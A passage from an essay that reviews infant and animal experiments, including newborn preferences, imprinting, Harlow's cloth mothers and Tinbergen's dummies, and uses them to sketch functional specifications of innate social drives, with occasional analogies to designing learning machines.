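Newborns' preference for faces may not come from a face detector. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion (2004), in *Can a Nonspecific Bias Toward Top-Heavy Patterns Explain Newborns' Face Preference?*, showed newborns photographs of faces with the features rearranged. The babies looked longer at a scrambled face with most of its features in the upper half than at one with most in the lower half. They had no reliable preference between a real face and a top-heavy scrambled one. A general preference for patterns with more in the top half would explain these results without any innate information about faces.

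In *Newborns' Preference for Face-Relevant Stimuli*, Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005) reported a problem for the simplest form of this account. Newborns preferred an upright face pattern to an upside-down one when the features were dark on a light background, but not when they were light on a dark background, although the upright pattern was just as top-heavy in both cases. The preference returned when the researchers put dark spots inside the light features, like pupils in the whites of eyes. So the preference seems to depend on contrast as well as the position of the features.

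In an ordinary nursery, all of these rules turn a baby towards faces. They predict different behaviour only when experimenters show the baby things it would never normally see. Inverse reinforcement learning faces the same ambiguity when it has data from only one environment. Experimenters can't raise a child without exposure to faces, though they have done this with some animals.

None of these experiments shows that newborns enjoy faces. A circuit in the brainstem could turn their eyes toward faces by reflex, without any reward. For the same reason, differences in how infants later diagnosed with autism look at faces may not reflect differences in reward.

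### What newborns will work for

Researchers can test whether a baby finds something rewarding by letting the baby control it. DeCasper and Fifer did this in *Of Human Bonding* (1980) with ten newborns less than three days old. Babies suck on a dummy in bursts with pauses between them, so the researchers first measured each baby's usual pause. For half the babies, a pause longer than usual switched on a recording of their mother reading a story, and a shorter one switched on a recording of another woman reading it. For the other half, the researchers reversed the rule. Eight of the ten babies lengthened or shortened their pauses, whichever produced their mother's voice.

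Parenting Science's *The social world of newborns* says such babies "voted for mom". The babies learned an action because of its result, which is much better evidence of reward than looking at something for a long time.

But no gene could specify what a particular mother sounds like, so the babies must have learned her voice, probably mostly in the womb. *Human Newborns' Perception of Male Voices* (DeCasper and Prescott, 1984) found that newborns didn't prefer their father's voice to another man's, even though they had spent several hours with their fathers since birth. In *Prenatal Maternal Speech Influences Newborns' Perception of Speech Sounds* (DeCasper and Spence, 1986), women read a passage aloud every day during the last six weeks of pregnancy. Their newborns sucked to hear that passage rather than a new one, even when a different woman read it. Parenting Science also describes an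 experiment in which four-day-old French babies heard the same bilingual speaker tell a story in French and in Russian, and preferred the French.

The innate rule behind all this could be "voices heard in the womb are rewarding", or it could be "anything heard often in the womb is rewarding", which isn't social. DeCasper and Sigafoos (1983) reported in *The Intrauterine Heartbeat* that newborns will also suck to hear a recorded heartbeat, which fits the broader rule. The roundworms' learned preference for 20°C was similarly consistent with more than one innate rule.

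Sucking is harder to interpret when it doesn't control the sound. In *First Sounds of Emotion* (2026), newborns sucked more during happy speech than during neutral or sad speech, which the researchers interpreted as a preference. Neutral and sad speech reduced sucking below its level in silence, which they thought might be withdrawal or freezing. *Newborns' attention to socio-emotional prosodic cues from voices* (2025) reports a similar drop when babies heard a nursery rhyme, whether it was narrated by an actress, hummed by her or synthesised by a computer. These researchers took the drop to mean the sounds had captured the babies' attention. In a reward function, sounds that reduce sucking would have a negative value under the first interpretation and a positive value under the second.

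### Fear of strangers

Some drives appear only after months of experience. Many young children are happy to see adults they know and frightened of adults they don't, especially when a stranger comes close or picks them up. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses this pattern as an exercise in specifying a drive from behaviour alone, but he doesn't feel strongly that the result describes real children.

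His sketch starts with crude detectors in the brainstem that use sight, sound and smell to signal that an adult is probably present. By default, this signal causes fear. But the circuit also receives the output of learned predictors, and if they predict safety, affection or comfort, it follows that prediction instead.

At the first meeting, the predictors have no expectation, so the child becomes scared and the predictors learn to predict fear. At the second meeting they predict fear, and the circuit's response matches. If the stranger then stays and plays, the child relaxes, because nothing bad has happened during a period of fear and there is a new toy to enjoy. The predictors learn from this too, so by the third meeting they predict a relaxed, playful time, and the circuit's response follows that prediction.

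In the format used earlier for spiders, the drive looks like this:

```
WHEN     sight, sound or smell suggests that an adult is near
IF       learned predictors do not expect safety or comfort
THEN     be scared
         train the predictors to expect this reaction
STRENGTH (more if the adult is close, touching or lifting)
FROM     (some months after birth: mechanism unknown)
```

A testable prediction of the sketch is that a stranger who leaves while the child is still crying will frighten the child sooner next time, but one who stays until the child calms down will not.

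Byrnes's original sketch of the fear circuit does not cover timing, but it needs to. Newborns have had almost no chance to learn that anyone is safe, so the circuit as sketched should make them afraid of every adult, including their parents. But a parent commenting on the post reports that their baby was equally happy with strangers and parents at first, and began to dislike strangers at about four months, although he could probably recognise his parents long before that. Sroufe's review *Wariness of Strangers and the Study of Infant Development* (1977) puts clear wariness later, in the second half of the first year, and stresses how much it depends on the situation. The fear circuit may mature late, or something may suppress it until the baby has had time to learn who is safe.

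Byrnes also suspects that a more accurate version would have two steps. An unfamiliar adult close by would raise the child's arousal (a faster heartbeat and so on), and the brainstem would treat high arousal as dangerous unless the predictors strongly indicated otherwise. In this version, a sudden loud noise just before the stranger arrives should make the child more afraid. We could not tell which version is right by watching ordinary meetings with strangers.

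It also would not show that the drive is specifically about people. In *On the Nature of Fear* (1946), the psychologist Donald Hebb argued that animals can fear something that resembles what they know but breaks the pattern. An infant who has learned a few familiar faces might find a stranger's face disturbing for this reason. This would explain the delay without an innate detector for adults, because the infant has to learn the familiar pattern first. A simpler possibility is that infants learn to expect something unpleasant from strangers, who tend to appear when parents leave or when a nurse gives an injection.

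*Infants' Responses to Strangers* (Brooks and Lewis, 1976) provides some evidence about the trigger. Unfamiliar children, adults of ordinary height and a very short woman approached infants aged 7 to 24 months. The infants reacted more positively to the children than to the adults, and they did not treat the short woman like a child, so height can't be the only cue. This fits a detector for adults somewhat better than a general fear of the unfamiliar, since the children were strangers too. But infants of that age have had plenty of time to learn the difference between adults and children.

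It is also unclear how common the fear of strangers is. Rheingold and Eckerman argued in *Fear of the Stranger* (1973) that many infants readily accept strangers, smiling at them and playing with them. The sketch can explain this if those infants have learned to expect good things from adults in general. But the same explanation could be given for any fearless child, which makes the sketch harder to refute.

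Premature babies could help separate the effects of learning and maturation. If the fear depends mainly on maturation, a baby born two months early should be about two months older, counting from birth, than a full-term baby when the fear appears. If it depends mainly on experience of people, this age gap should be smaller.

### When a partner stops responding

Infants also care about how an adult responds to them. *The Infant's Response to Entrapment Between Contradictory Messages in Face-to-Face Interaction* (Tronick, Als and colleagues, 1978) introduced the still-face experiment, in which a mother plays with her baby as usual, then looks at it for a few minutes with a motionless, expressionless face, and then starts playing again. When her face goes still, babies only a few months old typically look wary, try to get her to respond, and turn away when this fails. A meta-analysis, *The Many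 Faces of the Still-Face Paradigm* (Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg, 2009), confirmed that infants smile less, look at their partner less and become more upset, and that some of these effects continue after the partner starts responding again.

In the still face, the mother stops moving, smiling and responding all at once, and any of these changes might upset the baby. In *Emotional Regulation of Interactions Between Two-Month-Olds and Their Mothers*, Murray and Trevarthen (1985) tried to isolate responsiveness. They had mothers and babies interact through live video, then played the babies a recording of their mothers from earlier in the session. The mothers were just as lively in the recording, but their smiles and words no longer matched what the babies were doing, and the babies became distressed. When Rochat, Neisser and Marian (1998) tried a similar comparison in *Are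 Young Infants Sensitive to Interpersonal Contingency?*, two-month-olds did not react differently to live and replayed video. The evidence that infants dislike losing a lively partner is therefore much stronger than the evidence that such young infants notice when a lively partner isn't responding to them.

Even a clear reaction to bad timing might not come from a social drive. In *Smiling, Cooing, and "The Game"* (1972), John Watson described infants about two months old who could make a mobile turn by moving their heads on a pillow. After a few days, they smiled and cooed at it. Watson suggested that people become important to infants partly by responding to what infants do. On this view, the innate reward is for having an effect on the world, and infants come to want their parents' company because parents are usually the most responsive things in their lives.

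A machine built with Watson's rule might become attached to its parents or to light switches, depending on where it grew up. To distinguish his rule from a social one, we would need to test whether infants are more upset by losing a responsive person than by losing an equally responsive object.

### Helpers and hinderers

If infants preferred kind individuals to unkind ones before anyone could have taught them to, this would suggest an innate drive much closer to morality. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported such a preference in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007). Infants watched a wooden character with eyes try to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

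Other researchers objected that the climber bounced happily when it reached the top, so the infants might simply have liked whichever character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and concluded that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, which makes it easier to see what the climber is trying to do.

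The result has been difficult to repeat. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin about the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, exactly the number expected by chance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reports the largest test, ManyBabies 4, which included 567 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old in 37 laboratories. Among those who saw the hill scene with a climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Among those who saw the characters push a lifeless object instead, 55.85% chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

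A study of this size would almost certainly have detected a preference as strong as the original one. McMillan and colleagues are cautious about explaining the result, and mention the specific procedure used and the COVID-19 pandemic as possible influences. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point to meta-analyses that still find an overall preference for helpers when they include the studies that failed to find one. But pooling small studies can exaggerate an effect if researchers are less likely to publish null results.

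Woo and colleagues' own experiment used a different story, in which one puppet rabbit returns a bear's lost ball and another runs off with it. They tested 24 infants over video calls, and 22 looked longer at the helper, with an average of 10.1 seconds for the helper and 6.6 for the hinderer. In two further experiments, one of the rabbits acted out of character once in five times. When the uncharacteristic act came last, infants spent 54% of their looking time on the more helpful rabbit, compared with 61% in the first experiment. The 54% share was not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.074), but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the inconsistency weakened the preference. When the uncharacteristic act came first, there was no evidence of a preference.

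Even newborns seem to distinguish helping from hindering. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed five-day-olds two films side by side. In both, a grey ball moved as if trying to climb a slope. A second ball pushed it to the top in one film and to the bottom in the other. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping film, for an average of 45.6 seconds against 30.1, and so did 14 of 18 in a new group when the researchers repeated the experiment. When the first ball did not move by itself and the second pushed it up or down, newborns showed no significant overall preference.

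Five-day-old infants have had little time to learn about helping. But the films with helping also contain more movement than the control films, because the first ball moves by itself. In the helping film, the second ball pushes the first in the direction it had been moving. A circuit that responded when one object continued another's movement could pick out this film without representing help or harm. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that infants in earlier studies may have been responding to characters who align themselves with others, which would be a social response but not a moral one.

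The recent successes also measured looking, whereas ManyBabies 4 measured reaching. Woo and colleagues assumed that the two measures should agree, but infants might look longer at helpers without wanting them more. According to the show notes for It's Innate's *Episode 32*, a podcast interview with Hamlin, she has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory, though not online. For now, there is some evidence that helping attracts infants' attention, but poor evidence that infants find helpers rewarding.

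### Newborn imitation and Heyes's challenge

Newborn imitation once looked like even stronger evidence of innate social knowledge. Meltzoff and Moore reported in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (1977) that infants two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. A baby can see the adult's tongue but can only feel its own, so copying would seem to require an innate link between what it sees and what it feels.

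*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested 106 infants at about 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. At each age, the infants watched nine gestures and sounds and two moving objects for a minute each. If infants imitate, they should stick out their tongues more after seeing someone else do it than after seeing anything else. They did it more than after seven of the ten alternatives, but no more than after an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. Infants did not produce any of the nine gestures and sounds more often after its own demonstration than after every alternative.

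The study also shows how earlier researchers could have wrongly inferred imitation. Many had compared tongue protrusion only with mouth opening. When Oostenbroek and colleagues did the same with their own data, they found apparent imitation at one week (p = 0.028) and nine weeks (p = 0.002). The effect disappeared when they compared tongue protrusion with a happy face instead.

Some researchers still defend newborn imitation. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* notes that Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found imitation of tongue protrusion, and argues that most of the negative studies tested babies after their first week, when the response may already be fading. Oostenbroek and colleagues' youngest group averaged 11 days, so their results can't rule out a response that exists only in the first few days. But *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains*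 describes another explanation, that early tongue and mouth movements are stereotyped and connected with the development of feeding and breathing.

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that many abilities people regard as innate, including imitation and understanding other minds, develop through social experience. Adults constantly copy babies' expressions, so a baby often sees a smile while it feels itself smiling, and ordinary associative learning can connect the two. *The development of play face mimicry* puts the first systematic evidence of infants mimicking positive facial expressions at around seven months, or five months when they can also hear a matching sound, which leaves plenty of time for this learning.

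A direct test of the learning account has given mixed results. Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026), in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, gave four-month-olds two weeks of daily practice with a mirror, so they could see their own faces move. Afterwards, brain areas involved in movement and touch were more active when these infants watched facial actions, but the infants didn't mimic faces any more than before. Two weeks may be too short, or seeing and feeling a movement together may not be enough to make an infant copy it.

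Carruthers replies to this kind of challenge that learning can itself depend on innate, specialised systems. A desert ant searching for food keeps track of its direction and distance, so it can then walk almost straight home. It has to learn where home is on every trip, but it does so with an innate system specialised for navigation. Human infants might likewise learn whom to trust or what other people want with innate systems specialised for those tasks. If so, evidence that an ability improves with experience would not show that general-purpose learning produced it.

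The disagreement about innate drives is smaller than it looks. Heyes accepts that genes give human infants a greater interest in faces and voices and make social contact more rewarding, but she rejects complex innate machinery for imitation and similar skills. Byrnes would also expect a cortex that learns from scratch to need experience before it could copy a facial gesture, so the failure to find newborn imitation does little to weaken his theory.

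It does affect when some drives could start working. Byrnes explains sympathy and the wish for approval through simulations of other people's feelings. In his view, these arise because the learned idea of someone else being hurt overlaps with the learned idea of being hurt oneself. An infant can't have these simulations until it has formed both ideas. Toddlers who help a stranger have had more than a year to form them. Geraci and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that newborns become distressed when they hear another baby cry. Newborns must be using something simpler, perhaps a brainstem circuit that responds to the sound of crying.

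## Evidence from animal behaviour experiments

A newborn that becomes distressed when another baby cries could be responding to crying specifically or to any harsh, wailing sound. Researchers can't raise a child who never hears a cry to find out which. With animals, they can replace a parent with painted cardboard, raise an infant that has never seen a face, or put weights on a door to measure how hard an animal will push to get through it.

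These experiments can provide parts of a functional specification that infant studies don't, but only for the species tested. We can't infer how much a person wants company from how hard a mink pushes. The general form of the rules is more likely to apply across species, especially if Byrnes is right that all vertebrates have the same two subsystems.

### Dummies and triggers

The zoologist Niko Tinbergen argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) that an innate response depends on only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli (also called releasing stimuli). To find them, he made dummies with only some features of the real thing.

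In spring, a male three-spined stickleback develops a red belly, builds a nest and defends a territory. Tinbergen and his colleagues put models into more than 20 of these territories. The males attacked models with a red underside much more than models without one, even when the red models were crude and the others were realistic. A male outside his own territory fled from red models, and females followed only red ones. A model's posture could also change a male's response, from fighting when the model pointed head down to leading the way to his nest when it pointed head up.

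The part of the specification that deals with red looks like this:

```
WHEN     a fish-like object with a red underside is near
IF       male, in his own territory:    attack
         male, outside his territory:   flee
         female:                        follow
STRENGTH (greater towards males if the object points head down)
```

A male raised alone responded to the models in the same way before he had ever seen another stickleback. Later attempts to repeat the red-belly result have had mixed success, so the trigger may be more complex than a red belly alone.

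Watching real sticklebacks can't isolate the effect of the red belly, because in nature it comes with a male's shape, smell and movements. Experiments with dummies can separate these cues, but they don't show whether a male finds fighting rewarding or attacks by reflex. Piet Sevenster addressed this question in *Motivation and learning in sticklebacks* (1968) and found that males would learn to swim through a ring to get at a rival.

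Tinbergen's most famous dummies were of herring gulls. An adult has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip, and a newly hatched chick pecks at the spot until the parent brings up food. *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response in the Newly Hatched Herring Gull Chick* (Tinbergen and Perdeck, 1950) describes how chicks responded to cardboard heads with different bills and spots. Textbooks often cite this work as showing that chicks prefer red spots.

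In the original data, which Tinbergen had published in Dutch in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a head with a black spot than at one with a red spot. Tinbergen later blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red-spotted head more often than the others and the chicks might have lost interest in it. He adjusted his figures to allow for this, but never ran the corrected experiment.

In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), Carel ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues ran both versions using replicas of the original models. When they showed red more often, it was again not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed every model equally often, red was the favourite and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen had guessed correctly, but the figures he published later did not come from an experiment that tested this. The number of pecks depends both on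 how well a model matches the trigger and on how often the chick has already seen it, so inferring the trigger from peck counts alone confuses the two effects.

Tinbergen and Perdeck took their chicks from nests, where some had probably seen their parents and been fed. For *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009), Ross-Smith hatched eggs of a related species in an incubator. She found that inexperienced chicks pecked at a wide range of things and quickly adjusted to what they encountered. She also waited about two hours before testing chicks from the colony, because well-fed chicks beg less. A complete specification of the pecking response would therefore include its dependence on hunger.

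### Begging or feeding?

Tinbergen and Perdeck found that chicks peck more at a thin red rod with three white stripes near its end than at a realistic bill. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that chicks prefer the rod because a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, which makes the bill look narrow and its spot look long. Ross-Smith tested this explanation on 31 incubator-hatched chicks and found little support for it.

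Ross-Smith found more support for the idea that the rod looks like food. Parents feed young chicks soft items such as worms and small fish, which can be thin, reddish and banded. The chicks she tested tended to choose food that shared some of the rod's features. She also cites Conover and Miller's observation that chicks call when they peck at a model head but are fairly quiet when they peck at a rod. The chicks may therefore be begging from the head and trying to eat the rod. If so, researchers who counted only pecks were mixing the effects of two drives. Ross-Smith could not rule out a third possibility, that the rod's appeal is a by-product of how a chick's nervous system works.

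Arctic terns show even more clearly that a trigger need not match what it is supposed to detect. According to *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, chicks peck more at a red beak with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red beak their parents have in the breeding season. If we had assumed that the drive's purpose was to peck at a parent's beak and inferred the trigger from that, we would have got the trigger wrong.

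### Imprinting

A gosling that follows a boot has learned which object to follow, but no one taught it to follow things. Experimenters can choose the object. For *Imprinting* (1957), Julian Jaynes placed newly hatched chicks in an alley with a seven-inch green cardboard cube that moved around silently on threads, swaying slightly. Chicks did not evolve with green cubes, so any attachment to the cube itself must come from experience. The readiness to form the attachment is more likely to be innate.

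Following could be a reflex, so researchers also tested whether birds would work to see the object. In *Control of Behavior by Presentation of an Imprinted Stimulus* (1960), Neil Peterson reported that ducklings learned to peck a key when doing so let them see the object they had imprinted on. Like the newborns who changed how they sucked to hear their mothers, the ducklings seem to have found the result rewarding.

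In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses imprinting as an exercise in designing a drive. He admits that he has not read the literature deeply. His algorithm has two stages:

```
STAGE 1  13 to 16 hours after hatching
WHEN     a crude detector finds something mother-like
THEN     train a predictor to recognise what is now in view

STAGE 2  from then on
         stop training the predictor permanently
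WHEN     the predictor recognises what is in view
THEN     reward being near it and looking at it
         reward planning to get near it
```

The crude detector is in the optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus. It can't distinguish one goose from another, and it also responds to boots. The predictor learns from scratch, so it can store one goose's appearance in great detail. The genes don't have to encode that appearance, because they specify where the predictor's output goes. Whatever the predictor has learned, its signal reaches the innate circuit along a fixed line that means "mother". This solves the symbol grounding problem for one concept, provided something mother-like is usually in view at the right time.

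The experiments suggest some changes to this algorithm. Bateson and Reese (1968), in *Reinforcing Properties of Conspicuous Objects Before Imprinting Has Occurred*, found that inexperienced birds would work to switch on a flashing light. Byrnes's sketch gives no reward until the predictor has learned something, so the crude detector probably needs to provide some reward itself. This would also help the young bird stay near its mother while it learned what she looked like. Byrnes allows for something like this when he suggests that the detector might continue to play a role.

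The detector may also be more selective than boots and boxes suggest. *Development of Filial Preferences in Dark-Reared Chicks* (Johnson and Horn, 1988) reported that chicks raised in the dark came to prefer a stuffed hen to an artificial object, and that this preference depended on the head and neck, which did not have to be a hen's. The finding helped inspire Conspec, the innate face detector that Morton and Johnson proposed for human infants.

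Byrnes's rule that learning stops permanently also seems too strict. Salzen and Meyer (1967), in *Imprinting: Reversal of a Preference Established During the Critical Period*, let chicks become attached to one object and then housed them with a second, which the chicks came to prefer. "Slow the training down" would be a safer wording for the second stage. In the wild, where a gosling keeps the same mother, both versions would produce the same behaviour.

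### Monkeys raised without faces

Newborn humans turn towards face-like patterns, but they have usually seen a few faces before researchers test them. Two research groups prevented infant monkeys from seeing faces and reached opposite conclusions about whether this preference is innate.

In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), Yoichi Sugita kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. Sugita reported that they preferred photographs of human and monkey faces and could distinguish individual faces of both species. Each monkey then saw only human or only monkey faces for a month. Afterwards, the monkeys readily distinguished faces of the species they had seen but had great difficulty with those of the other species. Sugita concluded that monkeys are born with a broad sense of what a face is, which experience narrows.

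In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) wore welders' masks while raising three macaques by hand. The monkeys had toys, furry surrogates and plenty of play, and could hear and smell other monkeys. Starting when the monkeys were 90 days old, the researchers tracked their eyes as they looked at photographs. In the 19 pictures that clearly showed both faces and hands, all three looked more at the hands, whereas four normally raised monkeys all looked more at the faces.

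Arcaro and colleagues also scanned the monkeys' brains. In normally raised macaques, several patches of cortex respond more to faces than to objects, and these are well established by about 200 days of age. The face-deprived monkeys had no normal face patches, but they did have areas that responded to hands, bodies and scenes. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys, even after they had seen faces. This fits Byrnes's hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch, since an innate face module should appear without any experience of faces. A defender of innate modules could reply that the module was present at birth and was lost through disuse. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found such patches at birth, and that this reply makes the theory almost impossible to refute.

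Arcaro and colleagues also dispute Sugita's statistics. They point out that although his deprived monkeys looked at faces more than objects on average, the difference was significant only in his normally raised monkeys. The results for telling faces apart showed the same pattern. But a non-significant result from a few animals is weak evidence against a preference.

The two experiments also compared faces with different things. Sugita used objects, whereas Arcaro and colleagues' key pictures showed both faces and hands. People had fed and played with these monkeys by hand every day, so months of learning about hands could easily have outweighed a small innate interest in faces.

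The age at testing is a bigger problem, because human babies soon lose their preference for crude faces, and if macaques do too, a test at 90 days would miss it. *Face processing in animal models* cites a study of rhesus monkeys raised without faces and tested at three weeks, which supported an early, coarse response to faces. I think the evidence counts strongly against an innate face preference that lasts without any exposure to faces, but it doesn't rule out a brief early one like Conspec.

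### Cloth and wire mothers

Controlled rearing can also separate rewards that normally come from the same source. An infant monkey's mother provides both milk and something soft to hold. Many psychologists in the 1950s thought infants came to love their mothers because mothers fed them, which would make affection a learned value that grew out of hunger.

In *The Nature of Love* (1958), Harry Harlow tested whether infant monkeys become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. He took eight newborn macaques from their mothers and gave each one two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Only the cloth mother gave milk to four of the infants, and only the wire mother gave milk to the other four. Both groups drank similar amounts, and both spent far more time on the cloth mother. The infants fed by the wire mother went to it to drink and then returned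 to the cloth mother. If attachment came from feeding, they should have become more and more attached to the wire mother.

Harlow also let infant monkeys open a window to see what was on the other side. They worked about as hard to see the cloth mother as to see another monkey, and no harder to see the wire mother than to see an empty box. This suggests that clinging to the cloth mother was not just a reflex.

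So contact is rewarding in itself. The experiment does not isolate the trigger, because the two mothers also had different heads. In *Nature of Love: Simplified* (1970), Harlow and Suomi reported that infants preferred a rocking cloth mother to a still one and, when both mothers were covered in cloth, preferred one that gave milk to one that did not. Very young infants chose a warm wire mother over a cool cloth one. Several rewards seem to add together, with weights that change with age.

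Monkeys raised with cloth mothers grew into adults that had great difficulty mating and caring for their young. The cloth satisfied their drive for contact, but they missed what a real mother or playmates would have taught them. Someone who built a system with this one reward and left out the social environment might get an equally abnormal result. Because the experiments harmed the monkeys, few researchers would want to repeat them.

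### What an animal will pay

The spider example listed strength as "unknown". A choice between two things shows which one an animal prefers, but not by how much. Demand experiments measure strength by making the animal work for access and increasing the work required until it gives up.

Suppose reaching a resource is worth r to an animal, and pushing through a door of weight w is unpleasant by an amount c(w). The animal should push as long as r is greater than c(w), so if it gives up at weight w*, r is roughly c(w*). We don't know c, but we know it increases with weight, so if the animal pushes a heavier door for water than for toys, water is worth more to it. To say water is worth twice as much, we would also need to know how much each extra kilogram adds to c.

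Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, let 16 mink push weighted doors to reach compartments with different contents, including a pool, a second nest, toys and a raised platform. The mink valued the pool most. Shutting them out of it for a day increased their production of the stress hormone cortisol by an amount similar to a day without food. About 70 generations of breeding in cages on fur farms had not removed their desire for water.

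Researchers can also measure how much an animal uses a resource as the price rises. Economists call the result elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in amount used ÷ percentage change in price.

If making animals work 10% harder for access reduces their visits to toys by 20%, the elasticity of demand is −2; if it reduces their meals by only 1%, the elasticity is −0.1. Marian Stamp Dawkins proposed in *Battery hens name their price* (1983) that demand for other things could be compared with demand for food, because we already know that animals need food.

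The method also works for social rewards. In *Calves' motivation for access to two different types of social contact measured by operant conditioning*, Holm, Jensen and Jeppesen (2002) found that calves would work harder to be with another calf than to touch heads with it through bars. Researchers can also measure how strongly an animal is motivated to help another, as they have with rats that free other rats.

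Each of these measurements of effort holds only for the conditions of the experiment. A calf that has just spent a day alone may work harder than one that has not, so the result combines the drive's strength with its gate. An animal may work less hard for something it can't see from the door. It may also have learned that a place leads to something else it wants, in which case its effort reflects a learned value. Mink want the pool, but these experiments don't show whether they want to swim, dip their heads or hunt for fish. To find out, researchers would have to change the pool one feature at a time, as Tinbergen did with his dummies, and measure how hard the mink work to reach each version.

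### Lehrman's objection to "innate"

All the rearing experiments rely on the idea that a trait is innate if it appears without the relevant experience. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this idea in *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior* (1953). Lorenz, who founded ethology with Tinbergen, treated behaviour as innate if animals raised in isolation still showed it. Lehrman replied that it matters what the animal was isolated from. A bird raised alone still has experience of its own body and voice, and of whatever happened in the egg. He argued that calling its behaviour innate discourages research into how it developed.

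Lehrman's example was pecking in domestic chicks. Zing-Yang Kuo had opened windows in eggs and seen the embryo's heartbeat push its head up and down for days, long before it could peck. Lehrman suggested that these movements might contribute to the later skill. Hailman argued in *How an Instinct is Learned* (1969) that a gull chick's pecking is not fully developed when it hatches and depends strongly on experience. But not all improvement comes from practice. Ross-Smith notes that a chick's aim gets better over its first three or four days even if it spends them in the dark.

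Gilbert Gottlieb's experiments with ducklings, which he described in *Development of Species Identification in Birds* (1971), support Lehrman more directly. Ducklings hatched in an incubator prefer the call of a mother of their own species, though they have never heard one. This apparently innate preference depends partly on hearing the sounds they make inside the egg. When Gottlieb silenced ducklings before they could hear themselves, their preference became less reliable.

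Another of Lehrman's examples held up less well. He cited an experiment in which rats raised without anything to carry did not build nests. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt later pointed out that the experimenter had tested the rats in an unfamiliar cage, where they were busy exploring. Similar rats tested in their home cages did build nests.

Lorenz answered in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965) that an animal's fit to its surroundings requires information, which must come either from natural selection or from the individual's experience. A stickleback raised alone has had no chance to learn that rivals are red, so that information came from his ancestors, regardless of how his eyes and brain developed.

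I think Lorenz's reply justifies using the word "innate" in a specification, where we need to know which information the learner does not have to acquire. Lehrman's objection still limits what we can claim, because "innate" has to mean "present without this particular experience", and we have to name the experience. The objection also creates a problem for anyone who copies a drive into a machine, because the machine will lack experience that a bird gets before hatching, such as weeks of hearing itself in the egg.

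### Lorenz's reservoir

Lorenz also proposed a model of how drives work. As *Nikolaas Tinbergen* (2021) describes it, each instinctive act has its own energy, which builds up in a reservoir in the brain. A spring holds shut a valve at the bottom of the reservoir. A suitable stimulus pulls on the valve like a weight on a scale, and the energy flows out as behaviour.

The model explains why an animal that has not performed an act for a long time will respond to a poorer stimulus. The fuller reservoir pushes harder on the valve. If the pressure gets high enough, the valve opens without a stimulus, as when Lorenz's tame starling went through the motions of catching flies with no flies around. After the act, the reservoir is empty and the animal loses interest.

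In *Energy Models of Motivation* (1960), the British ethologist Robert Hinde accepted that this kind of model could describe and sometimes predict behaviour, but argued that it led people to mistake a metaphor for a cause. Nothing in the nervous system builds up and drains away like a liquid. Animals also often stop an activity because of what it has achieved. A bird might stop building because it now has a nest, even though it has not used up its "building energy".

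Both accounts predict that an animal normally eats when it has not eaten for a while and stops after a meal, so experimenters have to separate the act of eating from its result to tell them apart. Janowitz and Grossman did this in *Some Factors Affecting the Food Intake of Normal Dogs and Dogs with Esophagostomy and Gastric Fistula* (1949). Dogs whose food drained out through an opening in the throat ate far more than a normal meal. Putting enough food directly into the stomach beforehand reduced how much dogs ate, even though they had not chewed or swallowed any of it. Both results contradict a model in which the act of eating empties a reservoir.

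The choice of model affects how one would try to reduce aggression. In *On Aggression* (1966), Lorenz argued that aggression builds up in people too and needs safe outlets, such as sport. If aggression instead depends mainly on triggers and results, these outlets might not reduce it, and it would be better to remove the triggers. A functional specification therefore has to identify the correct causes at the functional level.

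### Fish that group without a reward for grouping

The objections so far concern how an innate drive develops and operates. A recent experiment with simulated fish suggests that a social behaviour may occur without any social drive.

Young zebrafish start turning towards one another about a week after fertilisation, and over the next two weeks they spend more and more time together. Hinz and de Polavieja found that a simple rule describes this. For a proportion p of the time, a fish turns towards another fish chosen at random, and otherwise it turns left or right by chance. With N₁ fish on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability that it turns to the first side is

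p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × ½.

In real fish, p rises from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with two fish on its left and one on its right should therefore turn left about 59% of the time. A natural interpretation is that zebrafish have an innate drive to approach other zebrafish, which strengthens with age.

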